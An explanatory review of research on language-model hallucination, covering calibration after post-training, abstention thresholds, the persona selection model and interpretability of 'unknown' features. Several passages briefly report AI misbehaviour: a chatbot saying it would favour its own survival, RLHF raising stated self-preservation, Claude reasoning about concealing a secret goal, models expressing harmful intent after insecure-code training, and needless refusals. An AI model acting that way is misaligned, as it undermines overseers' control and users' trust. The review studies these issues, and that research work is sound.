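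Huang and colleagues partly blame direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference alignment. DPO trains a model to widen the gap between its scores for a preferred response and a rejected one, and any further widening lowers the loss a little more. When they capped the gap while training a 7-billion-parameter model, high-confidence errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

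A model can become overconfident and still retain information about which of its answers are likely to be correct. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four families of open models on multiple-choice questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy was on average 9 percentage points wider after preference alignment than after instruction tuning, while accuracy hardly changed. Adjusting the temperature removed nearly all of the difference in calibration between the two stages, so preference alignment seems mainly to have made the probabilities more extreme.

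Huang and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They tested how well the variation in meaning among sampled answers separates right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. This separation may be harder on open questions than on multiple-choice questions with four options.

The effect also depends on the training method and on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics problems in three ways. The first was fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, and the second was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. In the third, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own attempts and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

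They then measured confidence before, during and after the written reasoning. Before reasoning, the original model's confidence scored 0.59, on the same scale, at separating problems it would solve from ones it would not. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 0.32, which is worse than chance. Yet the confidence of the model trained with reinforcement learning was informative once the reasoning was complete. Voting among only the most confident tenth of its attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered accuracy for the other two methods. The distilled model had the best score before reasoning, 0.64, but later in its reasoning it was more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones.

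This experiment started with an instruction-tuned model and covered only mathematics, so it can't show what the first step away from a base model does. It does show that a single calibration figure can hide large differences between stages.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Post-training can also cause fabrication when it teaches a model new facts. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, it made more errors about facts it already knew from pretraining. Stopping training early avoided much of this increase in errors.

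A likely explanation is that such examples train the model to give answers its existing knowledge doesn't support. This can easily happen by accident, since people who write example answers can't see which facts the model has stored.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found a related problem in which the false facts come from the model itself. In their illustration, a model working out which mountain is the tallest writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer makes the whole response more probable, including the false claim about Arizona.

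They trained six open models in this way on trivia and reading-comprehension questions. They turned false statements from successful attempts into multiple-choice questions, each with three other wrong options. After training, the models picked their own earlier falsehood 4.8 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions left out of training, the increase was only 0.2 points. Withdrawing a claim made almost no difference to how well the model memorised it. The models also became less likely to abstain on the facts they had invented.

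The models also became more likely to generate the false statements, not just to pick them from a list. The effect on each statement was modest, but between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact. This work extends Gekhman's concern to reinforcement learning rather than replicating the earlier experiment.

### Do benchmarks shape training?

Leaderboards don't train models, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that the influence is indirect, because developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. They have no experiment in which changing a leaderboard led developers to build a more cautious model.

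OpenAI's releases suggest that developers can resist the incentive. The company released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues' figures from the GPT-5 launch put its accuracy at 22%, against 24% for o4-mini, and its error rate at 26%, against 75%.

The argument is stronger when the same scoring rule is used in training. Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for everything else. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that a confident wrong guess then gets the same reward as an abstention, and cites evidence that this kind of training worsens calibration and increases hallucination. Because the reward is used to update the network's parameters, the incentive to guess is present whether or not the developer cares about leaderboards.

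Binary grading can't be the whole explanation. In Moon's comparison, overconfidence grew during preference alignment, which trains a model on which of two responses is better rather than on whether an answer is correct.

### Do models follow a stated rule?

Open rubrics are useful only if models can act on them. Moon tested this on twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a threshold of 75%, all twelve scored worse than a model that always abstains.

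Adding one line instructing the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain less often, the opposite of what the rule requires. A high abstention rate can therefore come from the wording alone.

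Poor self-knowledge isn't the only reason models respond weakly to confidence thresholds. Moon also showed the models their own answer and told them how likely it was to be correct. If that probability is 70%, a model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. When changing the threshold should have reversed the decision in this way, it lowered the probability of answering by only about 4 percentage points more than when the right decision stayed the same.

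Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned one model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, but 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to more than 93%.

A more dependable option is to have software outside the model block answers whose estimated correctness falls below the threshold. A stricter threshold then never lets more answers through. However, this method needs good estimates. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the result was sometimes worse than always abstaining.

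Larger models respond better. The four leading models in the open-rubric experiment abstained more as the stakes rose. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a prompt that asked for a confidence estimate, listed principles such as telling the truth, and announced scores of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the prompt reduced wrong answers from about 52% of all questions to 20%, but correct answers also fell, from 45% to 36%. Of the prompt's three parts, the reward for abstaining had the largest effect.

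Those scores make answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence, so fewer than 30% of GPT-5 mini's answers should have been wrong, but 35.5% were. The model responded to the incentive but overestimated its chances of being right. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had a much less predictable effect. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and a small Llama model answered 0.2%.

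### What users want

People may also prefer an assistant that answers over one that abstains. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, which would frustrate someone who wanted an answer as a starting point and planned to check it. If the people who compare responses during preference alignment share that frustration, they will train the model to guess even if every benchmark penalises errors.

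Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, so tests that don't state a confidence threshold are closer to ordinary use. Some errors also do more harm than others, as a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit does compared with a wrong guess about an acronym. An assistant that adjusts to a stated threshold could handle both, but in most conversations it would first have to work out the stakes itself.

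The most useful reply is often a guess that the assistant labels as a guess. Scoring that allows only correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out replies such as "I would guess", and Kalai and colleagues say that tests should eventually account for them.

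## The view that pretraining teaches many characters and no single self

Grading that rewards guesses can explain why an assistant makes up a birthday, but not why it claims to wear a blazer, since no test rewards that claim. Some researchers trace such claims to pretraining. A corpus has an enormous number of authors, and a network must infer what kind of person is writing to predict their text well. On this view, a base model can continue text as any of these people and has no identity of its own.

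### Why prediction rewards guessing the speaker

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A. Another third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author and doesn't identify which group that author belongs to.

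Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. Half of all statements in the encyclopedia then come from A. But if an article opens with five statements from A, its author almost certainly believes only A, and the chance that the sixth statement also comes from A is 98.5%. At that point, a model that ignores the author and predicts 50% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on which set comes next, while a model that infers the author has an average loss of 0.08. Training therefore favours the second model, even though nobody labels the authors.

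In general, the probability of the next token is an average over possible speakers:

q(next | text) = Σ P(k | text) × q(next | text, k)

The sum runs over personas k, and P(k | text) is the weight on each one given the text so far. Every new sentence changes the weights. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that the person answering questions on a health forum is a doctor, and the first answer is ten times as likely to come from a doctor as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on "doctor" is

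0.1 × 10 / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.53

A second answer that is equally telling raises it to 0.92.

The formula doesn't show that a real network keeps track of speakers, because any distribution over texts can be written as an average of this kind. Andreas therefore trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author in 98% of new articles. If each token is one statement and the sets don't overlap, even a perfect classifier would reach only 97.9%, because authors who believe both sets start with five statements from the same set one time in sixteen. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

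Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

### Consistent within a document, different between samples

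If a model averages over speakers, its text should be consistent within a document, because each sentence narrows down who could be writing. Fresh samples from the same opening should differ, because each starts again from the original weighting of speakers. Andreas's network showed both patterns. Of the articles it wrote, 31% fitted an author with the A beliefs, 33% fitted an author with the B beliefs, and 36% fitted only an author who held both sets. No single set of beliefs could have produced them all. Andreas concludes that it makes no sense to ask what such a model as a whole believes, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

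Consistency within a document depends on how well the network infers who is speaking, and networks often do this badly. Andreas had a version of GPT-3 continue the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died." It repeated the sentence, then contradicted it by adding that she had always made grilled cheese for the speaker when the speaker was a child. The small dialogue model from 2019 that ranked "I love running" above a consistent reply had the same weakness.

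### Simulators and role-play

In September 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus published "Simulators" on the online forum LessWrong. Janus calls a language model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. On this view, a model with no goals of its own can write the lines of a character who has goals. ChatGPT came out two months later. In *janus simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls thinking that it had learned to stop being a simulator. He changed his mind after reading another blogger, nostalgebraist, who described ChatGPT as GPT simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant.

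Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this view with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. A person would have chosen an object at the start, but the chatbot has only written answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works the same way. The conversation rules out some characters, but the network never selects one of those that remain.

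(The game has an easy fix, which is to let the chatbot write the object down in a hidden note. It can then read the note like any other part of the conversation.)

They use the same picture to sort a chatbot's false statements into three kinds. The chatbot may make something up, play a deceptive character, or repeat an error stored in the network, as when a model trained before December 2022 names France as the football world champions. Regenerating the answer should separate invented statements from stored errors, just as it separates invented birthdays from popular myths. Asking the same question in different contexts can expose a deceptive character. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

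Huang and colleagues found that tuned models often repeat the same invented answer, so regenerating an answer is a less reliable test after post-training. The model may repeat an error because post-training sharpened its probabilities, even if the error never appeared in the corpus.

The role-play account also covers a model's use of the word "I". Most speakers who use it in the training data are human, with bodies, fears and a limited lifespan, and a model can play such a character. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably put its own survival before his. Shanahan and colleagues describe such remarks as "role-play all the way down", with no hidden creature behind them and no "true authentic voice" of the base model that a jailbreak could uncover.

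They limit this claim to base models and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning. They also cite a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more likely to express a wish for self-preservation, which suggests that later training doesn't automatically remove the human traits that models learn in pretraining.

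### A character with missing details

A network that continues a speech by Barack Obama has plenty of evidence about the speaker, but the first networks to write as an AI assistant had almost no evidence about that character, because no such assistant existed when people wrote the training data. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argues that developers described this character very thinly and left the network to fill in the rest. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025) traces today's chatbots to Anthropic's 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Anthropic's researchers wanted a stand-in for future AI systems on which they could practise alignment research, so the original Assistant resembled a science-fiction robot more than a commercial product.

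"Helpful, harmless and honest" describes a good nurse, librarian or robot equally well, and it leaves open whether the Assistant has a body, remembers yesterday or minds being switched off. According to nostalgebraist, most of an assistant's noticeable traits come either from choices that people made early on, perhaps without much thought, or from the network's attempts to fill such gaps. Later models can also draw on what people have written about earlier ones.

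Even a technically informed self-description can be confusing. When an assistant calls itself a next-token predictor, it is describing the network, but the speaker in the conversation is the character. Nostalgebraist thinks developers should tell the Assistant that it is an AI and that it runs on a language model somewhat as software runs on hardware.

One reply to *the void* suggests testing this by training a model to write as a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, whose writings come from one coherent mind. If assistants with an invented character have problems that the Lincoln model lacks, the invented character was probably incomplete. The test would be imperfect because the model would still have to invent Lincoln's opinions on subjects he never wrote about, such as Python.

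### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave this family of ideas its current name, the persona selection model, and its most detailed statement. In their model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that persona.

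On this view, training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is. If an example shows the Assistant giving a certain answer, training makes characters who would give that answer more likely and other characters less likely. The health forum example involved the same kind of update, but this change is stored in the network's parameters and so lasts beyond a single conversation. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, and a conversation can again change how likely each one is.

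*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. A person can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona. The Assistant has no such body of writing, so on this view it inherits fragments of many speakers and may be a patchwork of their values.

Some of the behavioural evidence for the persona selection model is weak. Claude referred to "our ancestors" in an answer about sugar cravings, and assistants have said they chuckled at a joke. Popular science articles often mention "our ancestors", so a network could copy the phrase without modelling a human speaker.

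A model's claim to have used a nonexistent laptop is harder to explain as a stock phrase. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Chowdhury and colleagues that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also described making human mistakes with this computer, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line. Like the shop-running Claude's blazer and tie, these details are consistent with each other because they all fit a human speaker.

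An episode like the one in the shop could begin with a small weight in the mixture. Suppose post-training leaves a weight of only 0.1% on the possibility that the Assistant is human. A conversation about deliveries that is 100 times as likely with a human shopkeeper as with an AI one would raise the weight to 9%, and further evidence of the same strength would raise it to 91%. These invented numbers illustrate how a model could claim to be human very rarely in general, yet do so elaborately once a conversation has started to suggest it.

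Claims like these are hallucinations, because they are plausible, false and confident. They are also persona errors, because they give the Assistant a body or a possession that belongs to other speakers in the corpus. Their cause differs from that of an invented birthday, which a network produces because it lacks the information. The network behind the shop had instructions stating that it was a digital agent, and its corpus surely included many statements that chatbots have no bodies. It could have answered a general question about whether software wears clothes and still have written about the blazer, because the sentence suited the speaker it was imitating. Teaching an assistant to say "I don't know" about obscure facts might do little to prevent such claims.

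The same account can explain the opposite mistake, in which an assistant acts like a machine from a film. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and started its reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal. On this account, the network completed the sentence with the most familiar secret goal for an AI.

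The evidence from further training is stronger, because researchers changed the data and observed the effect. In one experiment, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century and the United States had 38 states. In another, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training data only described this behavior and included no examples of it.

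### Behaviour that fits no character

Some of a model's mistakes don't resemble those of any person or character in its training data. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model wrote in its reasoning that it does, but then answered no, before writing that the sum was correct after all and apologising for the confusion. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions.

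This case is hard to explain if the model is a mixture of speakers. Once the answer has begun with "no", the mixture should give more weight to speakers who think the sum is wrong, and the rest of the answer should defend that position. Other experiments do find this kind of consistency. For example, if a user makes the response to a harmful request start with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model often goes on to help.

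Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is combining two incompatible beliefs about the Assistant. One is that the Assistant answers "no" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and the other is that it is knowledgeable. They compare the network to an actor given contradictory stage directions.

Marks and colleagues attribute other unhuman errors, such as assistants saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", to the limits of the network. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. In both cases, the author is still writing a character. That would change only if there were a different kind of explanation, such as the author using the numbers to send coded messages. Marks and colleagues think assistants' strange errors are like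 the first two cases.

That reply puts the theory at risk of explaining everything, because any behaviour that isn't human-like can be counted as a bad performance of a human-like character. The theory could also have explained the opposite of some results from further training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a wish to harm people. Under the persona selection model, this happens because malicious programmers write insecure code. But careless programmers write it too, and there are far more of them, so a harmless result would also have been easy to explain. If the weight on a malicious Assistant starts at 0.1% and training multiplies its odds by ten, the model will still behave well about 99% of the time. To make a sharp prediction, someone would have to estimate the weights before the experiment.

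The bird names are better evidence because the opposite result would have been hard to reconcile with the many-characters view. Hardly anyone today uses the archaic names, so the training examples point clearly to a 19th-century speaker.

Researchers can also test whether an error comes from limited ability by having the network write other characters. If it miscounts letters as a schoolteacher and a spelling champion as well as the Assistant, the network probably lacks the ability. Limited ability can't be the reason if only the Assistant gets them wrong. Claude Haiku could add 3 and 5, since its own reasoning had the right sum. In that case, researchers could check whether the bias towards "no" appears when the network writes other characters. A bias found only in the Assistant's turns would point to post-training.

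The theory is therefore much more testable when it predicts how a specific change in the data will alter behaviour than when it explains a strange answer afterwards. Marks and colleagues don't present it as a complete account. They accept that the Assistant may vary with context, that post-training can teach new abilities and that a model can drop the character altogether. For example, assistants that have to repeat one word many times can eventually produce text that resembles their pretraining data, so repetition can apparently make a model abandon the character as well as degrade its answers.

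### What post-training may add

It is still unclear how much of the Assistant already exists in the base model. Some measurements of model internals support the persona selection model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models encode emotion as well as tuned models do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions linked to particular traits emerge early in pretraining and stay stable.

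But Marks and colleagues cite work that found internal features specific to post-trained models, which made up under 1% of the total in one study. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, so despite being few, they could matter a good deal for how an assistant describes itself. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the inherited share look larger than it is.

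Their coin-flip experiment is the clearest evidence that a finished assistant is more than a base model playing a part. They wrote a message in the user's voice in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the task that Claude prefers, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. If the model were only predicting the user's text, the Assistant's preferences should not affect how the coin lands.

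Researchers interpret results like this very differently. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is that the network itself has goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The opposite "operating system" view is that the network only runs the simulation and any goals belong to the characters. Supporters of that view can explain the coin result by saying that the Assistant's traits leak into other speakers' lines.

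Other observations make a hidden agent with consistent goals look less likely. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with technical data from a programmer's notebook file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Outside conversations, the researchers usually see no more sign of coherent goals in post-trained models than in base models.

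Agency doesn't have to come from imitating people. Reinforcement learning has trained networks from random parameters to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, without any human games to copy. But pretraining already gives language models many characters who pursue goals, and reusing them is probably an easier way to meet the demands of post-training than developing agency from nothing. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this will remain true as post-training grows. They had the impression, which they had not measured, that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially.

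One possibility between the two extremes is that post-training teaches a network when to switch characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it might write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's "I don't know" would be true, even though the network had the answer.

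## Do models register what they do not know, and can they learn to say so?

An assistant that invents a birthday gives an answer the network hasn't stored, which is the reverse of the Alice and Bob case, where the assistant denies having an answer the network has stored. Whether post-training can correct this depends on whether, after pretraining, the network's internal state differs between birthdays it has stored and birthdays it hasn't. If it does, post-training only has to connect that difference to the words "I don't know". If it doesn't, post-training can still make the assistant decline more often, but the assistant will decline questions it could have answered as readily as those it couldn't.

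The two possibilities predict different test results. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right when it has to answer them all. If it declines half of them at random, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) falls to 50%. On average it then gets 30 right and 20 wrong, so 40% of its answers are still wrong. With a perfect signal, it would decline only the 40 questions it would have got wrong. A falling error rate among the answers given is therefore evidence of a signal. The drawback of using an imperfect signal is that the model also declines some questions it would have got right.

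A calibrated base model with no record of a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so its probabilities carry information about what it does not know. It is less clear whether that information survives post-training, and whether it is available before the assistant produces an answer.

### Signals of ignorance inside the network

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters judge their own answers. They showed each model a question with the answer it had written and asked it to classify the answer as true or false. The probability it gave to "True", called P(True), tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and larger models were better at this. The team also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before writing an answer. This worked well on the kinds of questions used in training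 but carried over only partly to others. These results were correlations, because the team did not change anything inside the networks to see whether the output would change too.

Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models in 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. Some features were active on the names of films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others on names that it could not. When the researchers turned up an "unknown" feature, the chat model declined questions about famous names. When they turned up a "known" feature, it invented facts about obscure ones. The researchers had found these features in the base model, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining creates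 the features and later training links them to refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

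The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model could not supply a correct title. Recognising a name is only a rough sign that the model knows a particular fact about the person. An assistant that relies on recognition should therefore be most likely to hallucinate about people it has read about a little, and least likely to do so about people it has never read about.

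### Why a model answers anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model can carry a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. They measured the decision just before the model wrote its first token. Every possible first token has a raw score, and some tokens open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". The measure is a difference between two scores:

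Δ = highest score among all other tokens − highest score among admissions

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, meaning its likeliest answering token was about 26 times as probable as its likeliest token for admitting ignorance. The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

The tests covered ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them. Δ scored 0.81 on average at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

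To find the parts of the network behind this decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP layer, the two main kinds of component, an adjustable setting, where 0 switches the component off and 1 leaves it unchanged. They trained these settings to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to raise every setting in one run and to lower every setting in another. Components whose settings resisted the pressure made up about 5% of the network in a typical model.

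One group of these components promotes answering and tends to act in earlier layers than the other, which promotes abstention. Δ rose through roughly the first 80% of the network whether the model eventually answered an unanswerable question or declined it, then fell sharply only when the model declined. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining seems to be the default, and recognition overrides it. The two studies used different models, methods and questions, so their results don't directly conflict, but neither circuit necessarily describes language models in general.

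In the interventions, however, the abstention group seemed to push the models towards declining questions without much regard for whether they were answerable. Amplifying the group by a factor of up to three reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, a change of nearly the same size. Removing the group made the models answer more often, but hardly changed how well Δ separated the two kinds of question. The selection method helps to explain this, because Nguyen and colleagues counted a component as promoting abstention if keeping it switched off helped to separate the questions.

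Models distinguish questions that have an answer from those that don't mostly through the components that promote answering, which have a stronger effect when an answer exists. Removing these components lowered the separation score by 0.17 on average and, surprisingly, made the models answer more questions instead of fewer.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to read each component's contribution separately, instead of their sum. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, versus 69% for the models' own. Needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that wrongly answered questions fell only from about 30% to about 25%, so the improvement came mainly from fewer needless refusals. Classifiers that read the same number of other, randomly chosen components did no better than the models alone. On two datasets it had not trained on, the original classifier beat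 the models' own decisions by an average of 6.9 points.

This is good evidence that these models hold more information about when to answer than their behaviour reflects. But all the models had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show where the signal came from. Noticing that a passage lacks the answer also depends on reading, not on memory, which a model would need to notice that it has no record of a birthday. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have a right answer.

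### Errors that have nothing to do with ignorance

Even a perfect signal of ignorance would not prevent some false answers, because the model already has the facts it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. In their example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may answer Einstein because he is so strongly associated with special relativity, even though the clue rules him out.

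The researchers asked 2,925 such questions of models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, without web access. When the options were bare names, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many of the errors remained even when the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

A second set of 500 questions covered everyday choices with a tempting wrong option. For example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. On the full set, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

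Hu and colleagues attribute the error to the pretraining data. According to their theorem, the odds in favour of the shortcut are at least roughly the ratio of how often the two associations occur in the corpus. If short distances go with walking 50 times as often as car washes go with driving, the odds in favour of walking are at least about 50 to 1. But the theorem assumes that nothing else in the prompt changes the relative plausibility of the two associations, which excludes the evidence that should decide the question. The theorem therefore describes what happens once a model ignores the decisive detail, but doesn't explain why the model ignores it. Hu and colleagues accept that a model may avoid the error if it has often seen the two cues together in training.

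The experiments are more useful than the theorem here. The car wash question has an easy answer that the model could work out, so teaching an assistant to say "I don't know" would be the wrong remedy. A confidence signal could help only by prompting the model to check its reasoning, and the signal would have to be low even though the common association makes the wrong answer look likely.

### Training a model to decline

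The standard way to teach a model to abstain works only with training questions whose correct answers are known. In R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer finds out which training questions the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to express uncertainty on those and answer the rest. This avoids training the model to give answers it has no knowledge to support, which ordinary fine-tuning can do.

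Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, compared this approach with one that needs no answer key. They had each model answer a set of questions and used the average log probability of each answer's tokens as the model's confidence. They then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where its confidence was lowest and to repeat its own answer on the others. In the labelled version, they trained it to say "I'm not sure" on the questions it had answered wrong.

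The table shows results on 700 new questions, many of them about obscure people and things. The first three columns of figures give the share of answers that were wrong. The last column can be calculated from the others if the original model answered every question.

| Model | Wrong, original | Wrong, trained with labels | Wrong, trained without labels | Coverage without labels | Correct, share of all questions |
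|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% | 29% → 12% |
| Llama 3B | 59% | 21% | 17% | 28% | 41% → 23% |
| Llama 8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% | 56% → 32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% | 8% | 24% → 6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 34% → 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 42% → 16% |

Abstaining at random would have left the share of wrong answers unchanged, so all six models were using a real signal. But Llama 8B lost more than two-fifths of the right answers it used to give, and Qwen3 4B lost nearly four-fifths. Asaria and colleagues also report about seven abstentions that prevented an error for every one that withheld a correct answer. However, that ratio can't describe the settings in the table, where Llama 8B's ratio works out to less than two. It must come from a setting where models abstain less often and make many more errors.

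The labels made no detectable difference, although a test of this size could have missed a small one. Access to the answer key may not be the limiting factor, because the key identifies the model's errors only on the training questions. On a new question, the model can rely only on information in its own state. Two control experiments support the view that the training taught the models to abstain and did not teach them facts. Fine-tuning the models on their own answers to every question left their error rates about the same, and so did giving extra weight to the questions on which they were least confident.

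The method's main weakness is that it misses confident errors. In one analysis, the model answered 36% of all questions wrongly but with too much confidence for the errors to be flagged. The training then has the model repeat those answers, which may strengthen them. A consistency check also misses a false answer that the model gives every time, so the two ways of detecting hallucination that need the least compute share this weakness.

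### Rewarding abstention, or adding a checker

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain by trial and error instead of by example. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a separate checker that decides whether to show an answer. Both started from Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t points and "IDK" earned zero, so answering had a positive expected score only when the chance of being right was above t.

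The checker started as a copy of the original model and was trained on 8,000 of that model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. It judged an answer using only the question and the answer. A simpler filter used P(True), the probability the original model assigned to its own answer being correct, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on 500 other questions.

The next table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Training used questions from TriviaQA. No method was trained on NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into Google. The right and wrong columns give approximate numbers per 100 questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

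| Method | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open right | NQ-Open wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | −0.141 | 15 | 42 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 22 | 6 | +0.009 | 5 | 5 | −0.023 |
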